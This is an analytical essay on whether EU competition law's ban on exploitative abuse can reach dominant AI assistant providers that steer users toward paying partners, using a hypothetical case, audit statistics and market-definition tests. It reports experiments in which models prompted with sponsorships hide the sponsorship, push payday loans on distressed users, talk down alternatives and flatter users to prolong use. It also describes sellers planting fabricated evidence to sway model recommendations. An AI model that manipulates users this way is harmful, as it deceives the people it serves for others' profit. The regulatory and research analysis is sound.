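# Can competition law reach manipulation by dominant AI assistant providers?

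## What exploitative abuse is, and what it would mean for an AI assistant

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, bars firms from fixing prices together, merging into monopolies and misusing market power. Exploitative abuse is a misuse of market power in which a dominant firm harms its own customers directly, through unfair prices or terms. Many competition laws forbid it, including those of the European Union and the United Kingdom, but US antitrust law has no equivalent ban.

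AI assistants are general-purpose conversational services, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, that answer questions, recommend things and increasingly act for their users. People ask them which hotel to book or which phone to buy, and tell them a good deal about themselves. A dominant provider could skew its answers in favour of whoever paid it, or collect more personal data than users would give up if they had alternatives. EU law is the easiest place to examine whether the ban on exploitation covers such conduct, because the ban is in the Treaty itself and applies to every sector of the economy.

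### The ban in Article 102

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits the abuse of a dominant position if the abuse may affect trade between member states. A firm is dominant when it has enough market power to act largely independently of its competitors, customers and consumers. Becoming dominant is lawful. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), which set out how the EU's main competition enforcer reads the case law, note that a firm may become dominant on its own merits. A dominant firm has a "special responsibility" not to distort competition.

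The article then gives four examples of abuse. The first, point (a), is "directly or indirectly imposing" unfair prices "or other unfair trading conditions" (European Union, 2016). A case about a free assistant would probably have to rest on "other unfair trading conditions", which the Treaty does not define. Monti and de Streel (2023), in *Exploitative Abuses*, point out that, read literally, the phrase could cover anything that puts a buyer at a disadvantage, even a clause limiting the seller's liability, which would make Article 102(a) look like consumer law. Much of the legal difficulty comes from deciding how much more narrowly to read it.

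Lawyers sort abuses into two kinds: exploitative abuses, which harm customers directly, and exclusionary abuses, which harm them indirectly by keeping rivals out. Suppose one company runs the only ferry to an island. If it exploits the islanders by doubling the fare, or by making passengers give up their refund when it cancels a sailing, they are worse off that same day. If it pays the harbour to refuse a berth to a second ferry company, the abuse is exclusionary. The islanders may notice nothing for a year, but they later miss out on the better crossing the rival would have offered.

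The Commission has pursued both exploitative and exclusionary abuse. In 2021 the drug company Aspen settled an investigation into excessive pricing, an exploitative abuse, by promising to cut the prices of six off-patent cancer medicines by 73%. In Google Shopping, an exclusionary case, the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own price-comparison service over rivals'. The law firm WilmerHale's *Artificial Intelligence and Abuse of Dominance in EU Law* treats that decision as the model for cases against AI systems that promote their owner's products.

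The division between exploitative and exclusionary abuse is customary in practice. Akman (2024), in *A Critical Inquiry Into ‘Abuse’ In EU Competition Law*, notes that Article 102 itself does not make this distinction, and the European Commission accepts that a single act can have both effects. For example, only the carmaker British Leyland could issue the certificates of approval that its vehicles needed in the United Kingdom, and it charged more for certificates on imported cars. Owners of those cars overpaid, and the higher fee also discouraged people from importing cheaper cars.

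### Why authorities seldom bring exploitation cases

Dethmers and Blondeel, in *EU enforcement policy on abuse of dominance*, counted 43 cases in which the Commission found an abuse between 2000 and early 2017. Three of them involved exploitation. The count is nearly ten years old and leaves out the national authorities, some of which (the German, Spanish and French ones, for instance) were a good deal more active, but it shows that exploitation cases were rare at EU level. Monti and de Streel examined five Commission decisions that condemned excessive prices and found that none was about price alone. In each, the high price came together with something the Commission cared about more, such as splitting up the European market or keeping a competitor out.

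Official guidance has followed the same priorities. The Guidelines of September 2026 deal only with exclusion. According to the European Commission's web page *Application of Article 102 TFEU*, they replace guidance from 2009, which also dealt with exclusion. Dethmers and Blondeel recall that observers once expected a companion paper on exploitation, but it had not appeared when the two wrote.

Monti and de Streel give several reasons for this reluctance. High prices attract new firms, which bring prices down, and a price cap removes that attraction. Bad terms also attract entrants, who can win customers by offering better ones. The prospect of high profits is also part of why firms invest in risky products. In practice, it is hard to define what is "unfair" and to choose a remedy. An authority that rewrites a firm's terms must either keep monitoring the firm, which turns the authority into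 a regulator, or accept that the firm will adjust and the order will become outdated. Monti and de Streel conclude that the bar for intervening should generally be higher for exploitation than for exclusion, though they accept that in exceptional markets only competition law would help.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade body, paid for that research, though the authors state that the views are their own. The arguments are standard ones in any case. The argument about entry depends on customers noticing that they are getting a bad deal. Ferry passengers see the new fare on the ticket, but someone who receives a slanted recommendation may never find out, and then has no reason to look for a more honest competitor.

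### What the users of a free service can lose

Excessive pricing is the most familiar form of exploitation, and the EU courts test for it by comparing a product's price with its economic value. When an assistant is free, there is no price to compare. Balasingham and D'Amico (2024) observe in *Beyond Exclusion* that customers and consumers on digital platforms are more likely to face unfair trading conditions than excessive prices, but that most of the scholarship on when to intervene focuses on prices.

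A dominant provider can instead make the service worse, which competition lawyers call quality degradation. An assistant's provider might demand more personal data, slant the assistant's advice, or narrow the range of options users see.

The European Commission already counts lower quality and less consumer choice, alongside higher prices, among the harms that abuse can cause. Its definition of quality expressly includes a product's privacy protection, and its definition of consumers covers all direct and indirect users of a product, which could include people who pay nothing. Privacy also has the most developed precedent, in the German competition authority's case against Facebook for combining personal data.

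The Commission does not list impartiality as an aspect of quality, but the definition is open-ended. The argument for including impartiality is that advice is a large part of what an assistant supplies, so biased advice is a defective product, as a restaurant guide would be if its stars were for sale. On choice, the EU's General Court held in its 2022 judgment on Google's Android system that consumers have an interest in more than one source of information on the internet, and it linked that interest to plurality in a democratic society.

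All of this calls for some caution, because the Android judgment and the Guidelines are about exclusion. The Commission extends only the Guidelines' chapters on dominance and on justification to exploitative conduct. An authority could apply the rest by analogy, but it would have to argue for the analogy.

### Steering, persuasion and manipulation

Any assistant that makes recommendations steers its users, in the sense that the content, order and framing of its answers shape what they choose. A list of hotels, for example, has to put one of them first. An authority therefore cannot treat steering in itself as abuse.

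Suppose a user asks an AI assistant for a hotel in central Lisbon for at most €150 a night. Two hotels fit, and guests rate them equally. The Alba costs €120, while the Miramar costs €145 and pays the assistant's provider a commission on each booking.

In one version of the answer, the assistant lists both hotels, cheapest first, and says it has sorted them by price. This is ordinary steering. Some users will choose the Alba simply because it is at the top, but nobody has hidden anything from them.

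In another version, the assistant recommends the Miramar. It says that the rooms are quieter and that the user can cancel the booking for free, but also that the Alba is €25 cheaper and that the provider earns a commission if the user picks the Miramar. This is persuasion, because the assistant gives the user reasons to weigh and discloses the commission, which might make the user discount them.

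Now suppose the assistant calls the Miramar "the best match for you" without mentioning the Alba or the commission. It is past midnight and the user has mentioned being exhausted, so the assistant adds that booking now would mean one less thing to worry about. This is manipulation, meaning steering that serves someone else's interest and works by concealment or by exploiting weaknesses in the user's reasoning. The assistant does both here, though either would be enough. An honest mistake is not manipulation. If the assistant leaves out the Alba because its data are out of date, the user still gets poor advice, but the omission is not meant to serve anyone's interest.

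Article 102 does not use the word "manipulation", so an authority would have to prove unfair trading conditions. The manipulative features of an answer would be all or part of the authority's evidence of unfairness.

In August 2016, the competition law professors Maurice Stucke and Ariel Ezrachi asked in *Is Your Digital Assistant Devious?* (2016) whether the assistants of the day, such as Siri and Alexa, might leave their users worse off, and whether competition law could protect them. Two months later, *The Rise of the Machines* (Ezrachi and Stucke, 2016) described how this might happen. People who rely on a "digital butler" stop comparing prices and reading reviews themselves, while the company behind it learns the most they would pay and when their willpower is low. The company can then push some products, hide others, and call the result personalisation. Stucke and Ezrachi (2017) added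 that because users do not pay for the assistant, they should ask whose interests it really serves.

They were arguing from incentives. The most concrete evidence of manipulation they cited was the psychologist Robert Epstein's finding that biased search engine rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. Their warning is best read as a fairly specific prediction.

### A hypothetical case: Provider A

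The following case and its numbers are invented. Provider A offers a free AI assistant that 60% of assistant users in the EU use. Its two largest rivals have 20% and 10%. Partner hotels pay Provider A a commission, and the assistant favours them when users ask where to stay. It does not tell users that it favours these hotels or that the hotels pay.

Users pay Provider A nothing, so any harm to them comes through the room they book, which may be more expensive or suit them less well than one at a hotel they never heard about. Hotels outside the scheme lose bookings too, but an exploitation case would depend on the harm to users.

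The European Commission sets out three steps for an exclusion case: establish dominance, show that the conduct distorts competition, and assess any justification the firm offers. An exploitation case has the same first and last steps but requires different proof in between. An exploitation case against Provider A would have five elements.

1. Dominance. Provider A must hold a dominant position in a relevant market. Its 60% is a share of assistant users, and it counts for much less if the market turns out to include search engines and hotel booking sites.

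2. Conduct. The authority has to show that the assistant really does favour partner hotels, which means ruling out the possibility that they come up often because they are good hotels.

3. Unfairness. The favouring, or the silence about it, has to amount to an unfair trading condition that Provider A imposes on its users. Proof that some users booked a worse room would help, but would not settle whether a recommendation is a "trading condition" in the first place.

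4. A link between dominance and conduct. For Monti and de Streel, a firm exploits when it uses its superior position to extract benefits it would not otherwise receive. If the rival with 10% also takes secret commissions and keeps its users, Provider A can reply that its size has nothing to do with the matter.

5. No adequate justification. Provider A might say that the commissions pay for a free service. It would carry the burden of proving this defence, and the European Commission does not accept vague or theoretical claims, or ones that rest only on the firm's own commercial interests. The conduct must also be proportionate to its aim. That makes the secrecy harder to defend than the commission, since Provider A could tell its users about the payments and go on collecting them.

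## Showing that an assistant steers its users

An authority that suspects Provider A of favouring partner hotels needs to change the suspected influence, hold everything else constant, and count how often the answers change. A handful of answers cannot prove the bias, because any one recommendation might be right on the merits.

The right comparison depends on the conduct. If hotels pay the provider, the authority can ask the assistant the same questions with the payment arrangement on and then off. If the provider is steering users to its own booking site, testers can swap the names of that site and a rival's and see whether the recommendation depends on the name or the facts. A model may also be biased by training data in which famous hotels appear more often than obscure ones, or by web pages that sellers have written to influence it. Testers can check for this by describing invented hotels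 in identical terms and changing one detail at a time. An assistant may also flatter its users, or plead with them to stay when they say goodbye, so that they use it for longer. Single answers reveal little about this, so testers need long conversations and, preferably, the provider's records of how usage changed when it altered the design.

Steering that results from payment or from promoting the provider's own services is usually deliberate, because someone signs the contract or writes the instruction. Absorbed bias can be accidental, though that is harder to argue once the provider has measured the bias and left it in place. Flattery may begin as a by-product of training and become a choice when the provider sees that it raises usage.

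### The French test of May 2026

Between 20 and 30 May 2026, the French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, put 550 shopping questions to ChatGPT and Gemini. It sent them through each company's API, the connection that software developers use, with web search switched on. It published the results in an advisory opinion on AI agents, *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026). The authority generated the questions automatically and checked them by hand. Of these, 350 were "discovery" questions, written as if by someone who wants to buy something: 100 about electronics, 100 about household appliances, 100 about transport, and 50 about hotels and other lodging. The other 200 followed up on electronics and appliances by asking for priced offers from French retailers.

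The authority then recorded which sites each assistant consulted and which ones ChatGPT cited. Gemini's API returned answers without citations, so the comparison exists only for ChatGPT. On the discovery questions, ChatGPT consulted the discussion site Reddit 306 times, a rate of 87.4%, and cited it twice, which the authority reports as 1.0%. Two in 350 is 0.6%; the authority seems to have divided by 200, the number of follow-up questions. The gap was also large for Wikipedia, which ChatGPT consulted 112 times and cited seven times. ChatGPT cited retailers at a higher rate. On the follow-up questions, it consulted the electronics chain Darty 68 times and cited it 52 times.

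A difference between the sources an assistant reads and those it cites is not evidence of steering, since the assistant might reasonably read Reddit for opinions and cite a shop for the price. But when the two differ, users who check the citations and auditors who rely on them see only part of what went into the answer.

The two assistants also behaved differently. ChatGPT ran four web searches for almost every question, often in English even though the questions were in French. Gemini averaged 2.8 searches on discovery questions and more than six on follow-ups, where it relied on price-comparison sites and consulted one, Idealo, 87% of the time. For the 50 lodging questions, ChatGPT cited 152 different domains and Gemini 276. The authority concluded that the choice of assistant strongly affects the sources and therefore the answer. A rival assistant is therefore a poor benchmark in the case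 against Provider A, because two assistants can recommend different hotels for reasons unrelated to commissions.

The authority warned that the results have no statistical significance and cannot be treated as findings, and that the APIs may behave differently from the apps people use. The test also had no condition without payment, so it shows where assistants get their information but not whether money affects how they use it. The authority published its data and code and invited others to build on them.

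### Advertising and partnerships

Assistants now carry a great deal of advertising. Google put ads in AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, on desktop in May 2025 and had extended them to eleven more countries by December (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, *Just Ask for a Table*, 2026). OpenAI launched ads in February 2026 in ChatGPT, which more than 1.2 billion people use each week. The pilot reached Europe in August, according to a MediaPost headline (*OpenAI Expands Advertising Pilot In 31 European Markets*, 2026). By the end of that month, the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, OpenAI announced (*A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026). On 21 October, OpenAI reported more than 100,000 advertisers and 89 countries (*ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*). The Information reported 20,000 advertisers in late August and gives the number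 of countries as 83 (*OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*).

The Autorité de la concurrence reports that OpenAI first charged $60 for a thousand views of an ad and that the price had dropped to $25 by April 2026, with clicks costing $3 to $5. It suggests that advertisers may be paying for how precisely an assistant can profile its users. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom language model that interprets what the user wants over several turns of conversation, runs the auction and serves the ad.

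OpenAI says advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers. It also promises to label ads clearly and to keep them out of emotionally vulnerable or otherwise sensitive conversations, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). During an inquiry by France's Autorité de la concurrence, providers said that separate systems produce the answers and display the ads, and one added that it was technically impossible for ads to affect answers. These are the companies' own accounts, and the May test did not check them.

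The authority then added that no such finding had emerged for partnerships other than advertising. This matters for Provider A, whose commissions come from partner hotels rather than labelled ads, although the authority did not find that partnerships do influence answers. Even if every assurance that ads are kept separate from answers is true, those assurances do not cover the hotel commissions.

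The authority raised several related concerns. "Conversational" ads, which are still being tested, let users click on an ad to chat with the advertiser, and users may mistake that chat for the assistant's own recommendation. Website publishers worried that a provider that controls the advertising technology could favour ads for its own services or its partners'. An assistant answering a shopping question usually shows only a few options, and the provider sets their number and format. A short list is good for users if it fits their request, but the selection criteria are opaque, so users cannot tell whether the list serves them or the platform. The authority considers that such conduct could amount to an anticompetitive practice, particularly self-preferencing, but it was describing risks in the sector and did not find that any company had done this.

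### How easily payment changes an answer

Experiments show that a provider could sell recommendations without rebuilding its model, by adding a sentence or two to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question and that the user does not normally see. Maier and colleagues repeated a study by Wu and colleagues in which the model was set up, through its system prompt, as a booking assistant on a flight site with sponsorship deals with three airlines. When a user asked for help getting to Mumbai, the model could offer a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or an unsponsored one on a comparable schedule for $500 to $700.

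Ten open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of 1,000 trials. Two OpenAI models did so in 53.0% of 200. Rates ranged from 17% for Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini to 81% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B. In another experiment, the user had already chosen the unsponsored airline. The open-weight models still brought up a sponsored alternative in 42% of trials, and in 72% of those they did not clearly disclose the sponsorship. In the worst result, both OpenAI models, prompted to promote payday lenders, recommended one to a user in financial distress in every trial.

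The experiment shows how easily a provider could sell an assistant's recommendations. It is not evidence that ChatGPT or any other commercial assistant does so, because the researchers wrote the sponsorship instructions themselves and the OpenAI models they tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, are old. When users first asked for a neutral comparison table, sponsored recommendations fell to 1.0% on the open-weight models and to zero on OpenAI's, so the models had been able to compare the flights properly all along. Unfortunately, this simple defence protects only users who think to ask for a table.

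The mistakes Maier and colleagues made may be as useful to an authority as their results. Like many such studies, theirs used a second model as a "judge" to classify the answers. At first the judge's text limit was too low and cut it off before it gave a verdict, so the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%, where the original study implied about 65%. In another early run the judge had access to the model's hidden reasoning, which contained the words "Sponsoring Partners", and it classified the assistant as having informed the user. The measured concealment rate was therefore 3%, against about 96% in the original. The first mistake would lead an authority to drop a good case, and the second could let a company sincerely claim that its assistant disclosed everything. The team caught both errors by comparing its results with published figures, which an authority auditing a new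 product would not have.

Reading the system prompt would reveal the kind of arrangement that these experiments imitate, but a provider could also sell influence inside the model, where the prompt would not show it. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) describes a method for doing this. It identifies "brand-specific neurons", internal units whose activity affects how readily the model recommends a given brand, and finds that stronger adjustments to them made the brand more prominent in the answers. General tests of quality would not help much either. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), telling models to work ads into their answers lowered their scores on certain standard benchmarks by only about 2%. An authority therefore does best to compare the assistant's answers with and without payment.

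### Whether users notice

The best evidence on whether assistants steer their users comes from two preregistered experiments with 2,012 people in the United States, reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). Participants, all regular readers of e-books, picked a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles and expected to receive it. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time. Some participants used a search engine, and others used a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were current at the time but have since been overtaken.

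| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

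The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually promoted, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. In the plain persuasion condition, only 22.3% of participants reported any bias, although those who did could usually tell which books the chatbot was promoting.

Two comparisons in the table matter most for a competition case. The rate did not differ significantly between a search engine and a chatbot that merely listed sponsored books first, but telling the chatbot to persuade raised it by 34 points. What the assistant says about the options therefore deserves at least as much attention as the order in which it lists them. In the second comparison, an explicit warning and a "Sponsored" tag lowered the rate by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant, so it is doubtful that the usual disclosure duties would help users much.

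The chatbots rarely made false statements. They wrote longer and warmer descriptions of sponsored books, tailored them to the reader, and added caveats to descriptions of the other books. Users were especially likely to choose a sponsored book when the model had talked down the alternatives or barely described them. Salvi and colleagues did not vary these tactics separately, so this is a correlation. An auditor can still use it to decide where to look, because an answer with no false statement about the partner hotel can mislead through what it leaves out about the others.

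The experiment is less clear about harm. Participants could swap their book for a $1 bonus, and between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between conditions. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion conditions, but most people who had kept a book stuck with it. Salvi and colleagues take this to mean that the chatbots had produced real conviction. It may also mean that many readers were content with any of several books. Participants weren't spending their own money, the experiment took one sitting, and the sponsored books were on average no worse or more expensive than the others. Harm would be clearer if an assistant steered users to a hotel that cost them €25 more a night.

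Providers may also have a commercial reason to leave ads unlabelled. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which collects people's preferences among ways of placing ads in answers, starts from the concern that an ad inside an answer may read more smoothly without a label and feel intrusive with one. Complaints about these practices will probably be slow to arrive, so an authority that relies on them would start investigating late.

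### Preference for the provider's own services

Evidence on self-preferencing by assistants is much thinner and concerns attitudes more than recommendations. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports word-association tests in which models overwhelmingly paired positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives. When the researchers told a model that it was a different one, its preference shifted to the new identity. The bias therefore seems to depend on the identity the model is given, which a provider can change by editing a line of instructions.

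*Value Leakage* (2026) found no such loyalty in two newer models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Researchers showed models a post that carried the name of one AI company or none, then asked them to estimate the chance that language models would lead to artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most tasks. The two models gave the same estimates when the post carried OpenAI's name. But neither study tested whether a model would send customers to a company's booking site, which is quite different from favouring the company in a forecast.

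One lead in the French data is that Gemini consulted YouTube, which Google owns, in 19.4% of cases on discovery questions, more often than any other site, while ChatGPT consulted it in 8.6%. The Autorité de la concurrence also noticed that Gemini's web version seems to draw on more of Google's own applications than the API does. Both facts have possible innocent explanations, such as a search tool that handles video well. To learn more, an authority would have to take a question for which the provider's service and a rival's are equally good, swap the names, and see which one the assistant recommends. Any preference for the provider's service is a choice if it comes from the provider's ranking rules or instructions, but it may have started as an accident if it comes from training text that happens to feature the company's products heavily.

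### Bias from training data and from sellers' text

An assistant can favour some sellers without anyone paying for it. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave three commercial models lists of ten skincare products, one from a well-known brand such as CeraVe and nine from invented brands. When the products had the same price, rating, reviews and description and differed only in brand name, the models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials.

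The models strongly preferred famous brands when products were identical, but in head-to-head comparisons an invented brand won about half the time once its rating was 0.075 of a star higher. Across the tests, price, rating and reviews explained 82.4% of the variation in the models' rankings, while brand explained only 1.2%. Shopping questions rarely involve identical products, so a brand's fame probably matters less in practice than the first result suggests.

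Sellers can exploit the same weakness by writing for models, which marketers call generative engine optimisation. Chu and Hou left the specifications identical and added an invented clinical trial to the unknown brand's description. The models then recommended it over the famous brand 73% of the time, up from about 4%, with rates ranging from 55% for Claude Sonnet to 99% for Gemini 3 Flash. Ordinary sales pressure, such as a warning that stock was running out, had little effect. The fake evidence had about the same effect as an extra 0.17 of a star and cost nothing to produce. No human shoppers took part, so the study measured recommendations, not purchases.

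This affects how an authority should audit Provider A. If it only compared how often the assistant recommends partner and non-partner hotels, the partners could come out ahead without any payment, just because most of them are big chains with well-written websites. An on/off comparison avoids this problem because the chains are just as famous in both conditions.

*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) gives a reason not to treat sellers' text as outside the provider's control. The paper simulated a market with six sellers, a platform that ranked their products, and a shopping agent with biases based on published measurements, such as Claude Sonnet 4 choosing from the top half of a product list 77% of the time. It measured harm by consumer surplus, defined as the quality of the product chosen minus its price. When only the sellers optimised their text, surplus rose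 9.6%, because the better sellers could afford to do more of it. When only the platform learned to exploit the agent, surplus fell 27.0%. When both happened, it fell 37.1%.

In the simulation, sellers' text did harm only when the platform ranked products purely by sellers' bids, with no weight on quality. That sharp threshold may well come from the model's assumptions, and the percentages should not be read as estimates of what shoppers lose today. The underlying point is still plausible, because sellers write the text but the provider decides how much payment affects what the assistant sees first. A provider could also arrive at a harmful rule by trial and error because it raised revenue, without anyone intending to exploit users.

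### Design that prolongs use

A provider that sells advertising earns more when people stay longer and reveal more about themselves. Goutbeek (2026), in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, a paper for the Brussels think tank the European Policy Centre, argues that this gives companies a reason to build assistants that flatter users and encourage them to become attached. Part of the flattery comes from training, because the people who rate a model's answers like agreement and compliments, and the model learns to produce them. That can happen without any plan to prolong use. But Goutbeek argues that companies know how to build less agreeable assistants, so keeping the flattery is a design choice.

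The strongest evidence he cites is a randomised trial with 3,532 participants, in which relationship-oriented AI increased emotional attachment. Participants assigned to more frequent use wanted to use AI more, but their well-being did not measurably improve. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in favour of a newer model, protests from users who had grown attached to it led the company to bring it back within days.

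Other figures are harder to interpret. Goutbeek reports that GPT-5 proposed a follow-up in 99% of cases in which users mentioned mental distress. This may be a way to hold on to vulnerable users, or it may be decent care, since ending the conversation there might be worse. Counting follow-ups cannot distinguish the two. Testers would need to see what the follow-up says, such as whether it points the user towards other people or makes them feel guilty for leaving. They would also want to know what the provider measured when it chose the design. If the provider compared two versions in internal tests and shipped the one that kept people talking although they felt no better, that would be much stronger evidence of steering than any transcript.

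### The audit of Provider A

Suppose the authority audits Provider A. It writes 2,000 requests for hotels, varying the city, dates, budget and type of traveller, and randomly splits them into two groups of 1,000. For the first group, the assistant runs as usual, with the commercial arrangement on. For the second, Provider A switches the arrangement off and changes nothing else. Outside researchers could not run this test because they cannot turn the arrangement off. The authority would need Provider A's cooperation or the legal power to compel it.

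The assistant recommends a partner hotel in 36% of answers with the arrangement on and 24% with it off, a difference of 12 percentage points. Some difference would arise by chance even if the arrangement had no effect, so the authority calculates a margin of error. The standard error of the difference is √(0.36 × 0.64/1,000 + 0.24 × 0.76/1,000), or about 2 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of roughly 4 points and a 95% interval from about 8 to 16 points, well above zero.

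Partner hotels receive 360 recommendations with the arrangement on and 240 with it off. Their merits are the same in both conditions, so they can explain the 240 but not the extra 120, which make up a third of the recommendations partners receive with the arrangement on. This answers Provider A's most obvious defence, that partner hotels come up often because they are good.

Provider A could still attack the method. If the 2,000 requests are rewordings of a few dozen questions, the answers are not independent and the true interval is wider than the formula gives. Provider A could also challenge how the authority decided what counts as a "recommendation", which Maier and colleagues got wrong at first. The authority should therefore keep every answer, publish its classification rules, and have people check a sample.

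A better objection is that the "arrangement" may include more than money. Partner hotels might also send Provider A live prices and room availability, and there is good reason for an assistant to favour a hotel with a confirmed free room. Online sellers told the Autorité de la concurrence that precise, structured product data make their offers easier for assistants to use. The authority could separate the two effects by adding a third condition, with the data feed on and the commissions off. Without it, the audit proves that the arrangement as a whole changes the answers, which is a slightly weaker finding than proof that the commissions change them.

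The 12-point estimate could also be too low. If Provider A has trained its assistant on past bookings, many of which resulted from earlier favouring, the model may keep favouring partners after the switch is off. The 24% figure would then be too high.

Even a perfect audit could not establish intent. The figures would be the same whether an engineer had written "prefer partner hotels" or a system built to maximise revenue had developed the preference without that instruction. To establish intent, the authority needs the system prompt, the contracts with the hotels, and any internal tests that show what Provider A knew. Provider A's knowledge is easier to establish from the day it receives the audit results.

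The audit also does not measure harm, because it only counts recommendations, and an extra partner hotel may be as cheap and suitable as the one it replaced. With little extra work, the authority could use the saved answers to compare the price, location and guest ratings of the hotels recommended in each condition. If users in the first condition are offered more expensive or worse rooms for the same request, the authority can use the difference to measure how much the arrangement could harm users.

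The tests still don't show how real users respond. A 12-point rise in recommendations does not mean a 12-point rise in bookings, because some people will ignore the advice or look elsewhere. The results of Salvi and colleagues suggest that the effect on users depends heavily on the wording, so the authority should record how the assistant describes the hotels and whether it mentions the alternatives. Test prompts also lack a real user's conversation history, and the assistant may behave differently in the app. Provider A's own booking records would be the best evidence, especially if it introduced the commissions in some countries before others. The authority could then compare what users booked and paid with and without the commissions.

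## Defining the market and proving dominance

A sound audit would show that Provider A steers its users, but Article 102 applies only to dominant firms. Since Provider A's 60% is only a share of assistant users, the authority first has to define the product and geographic market. It then measures market shares and checks whether new rivals, users who switch, or powerful customers constrain Provider A despite its size.

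### What an assistant competes with

The European Commission's *Commission Notice on the definition of the relevant market* (2024) defines the product market as everything customers regard as interchangeable with the firm's product, given its characteristics, price and intended use. Only products that exert "effective and immediate" pressure belong in it. The Commission considers weaker and merely potential competitors when it later assesses market power.

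The authority would probably start with a market for general-purpose assistants. Provider A would call this too narrow, because someone looking for a hotel can also use a search engine or a booking site, and it might propose a market for finding hotels online. The Autorité de la concurrence estimates that assistants send less than 5% of the traffic to French retail sites, and thinks this could reach nearly 25% by 2030. If hotels are similar and Provider A accounts for 60% of the traffic from assistants, its share of the wider market would be at most 3% now and could reach about 15% in 2030.

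Referral traffic understates an assistant's influence, since a user can take the recommendation and then type the hotel's name into a browser. Provider A still has a serious argument that people can keep an assistant for emails and homework and use a booking site for hotels at no cost. The authority would reply that a booking site lists hotels, whereas an assistant interprets a request and recommends one or two, in the same place where the user does other tasks. To settle this, the authority needs evidence of what users would do if the assistant got worse.

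Provider A also serves two groups, users and hotels. The law firm CMS's *Revised European Commission Notice on the definition of the relevant market* notes that the Commission may define one market for a whole platform or separate markets for each side. For a case about exploited users, the user side matters most. If the markets are separate, Provider A could be dominant on the user side even if hotels get few of their bookings through it.

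The geographic market could be smaller than the EU, because assistants handle some languages better than others and providers launch features country by country. Google's AI Overviews were still unavailable in France in mid-July 2026. Article 102 could still apply to a national market, since it requires dominance only in a substantial part of the EU, and the European Commission notes that even a single port has been enough. But the authority would need national figures, because a provider with a 60% share across the EU might have 75% in one country and 35% in another.

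### Testing the boundary when the price is zero

Competition authorities often define a market with a thought experiment called the SSNIP test (for "small but significant and non-transitory increase in price"). They suppose that one company controls every product in the proposed market and raises prices by 5 to 10%. If so many customers would leave that the increase would lose money, they must have good alternatives outside that market, so the authority adds the closest one and repeats the test. If the increase would be profitable, the market is wide enough.

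This fails for a free service, because a 10% increase on a price of zero is still zero. Introducing a small fee doesn't help either, because users who left might object to paying at all, so their leaving would be weak evidence of how good the alternatives are. HSF Kramer's *A new EU market definition notice fit for new market realities* (2024) explains that for free products the Commission has looked at the qualities of the service and asked what users would do after a small but lasting fall in quality. This is the SSNDQ test, in which "decrease in quality" replaces "increase in price".

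For assistants, the fall in quality could be a rise in the influence of commissions on answers. Suppose this brings in 10% more revenue per user, and that the original margin, meaning revenue minus the cost of serving the user, was 60% of revenue. The critical loss is the share of use the company can lose before the change stops paying:

Critical loss = D / (D + m) = 10 / (10 + 60) = 14.3%

Here D is the gain in revenue per user and m is the original margin, both as percentages of original revenue. An example shows where the formula comes from. Suppose a company has 1,000 users who each bring in €10 a year and cost €4 to serve, for a profit of €6 each, or €6,000 in all. After the degradation, each user brings in €11 and the profit per user is €7, so the company needs 857 users to earn the same €6,000. It therefore breaks even if it loses 143 users, or the equivalent in reduced use. If it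 loses 100, its profit rises to €6,300, and if it loses 200, its profit falls to €5,600.

The authority compares this threshold with the loss it expects. Suppose a survey suggests that 20% of Provider A's use would go elsewhere, with 12 percentage points going to other assistants and 8 to search engines and booking sites. Provider A is not a market on its own, because 20% exceeds the 14.3% threshold. A single company that owned every assistant would lose nothing when users moved between them. If rivals' users behave similarly, it would lose only the 8% that went to search engines and booking sites. That is below the threshold, so the degradation would be profitable and assistants would form a market of their own.

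The second result is less certain than it looks. If every assistant got worse at once, some people who would have switched to a rival assistant would switch to a search engine instead. If half of them did, the loss would be 14%, just below the threshold, so slightly different survey results would put search engines in the market.

The answer also depends on the margin. The critical loss falls from 25% at a margin of 30% to 10% at a margin of 90%, because each lost user takes away more profit. A higher margin therefore makes the market more likely to include search engines. The margin on a free assistant is hard to establish because every answer uses computing power, and the Autorité de la concurrence reports that the total cost of answering can far exceed the cost of training the model. If free users bring in only as much as they cost, the margin is zero and the critical loss is 100%, so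 the company has no profit to lose by making the service worse. A provider that loses money could still be dominant, since the EU courts have accepted that a dominant firm can be unprofitable for a time.

Quality is also hard to measure, as Copenhagen Economics' *Quality* points out, and impartiality has no standard unit. In the audit of Provider A, the commercial arrangement raised recommendations of partner hotels by 12 percentage points. This gives a rough measure, and a survey could describe a change of that size to respondents.

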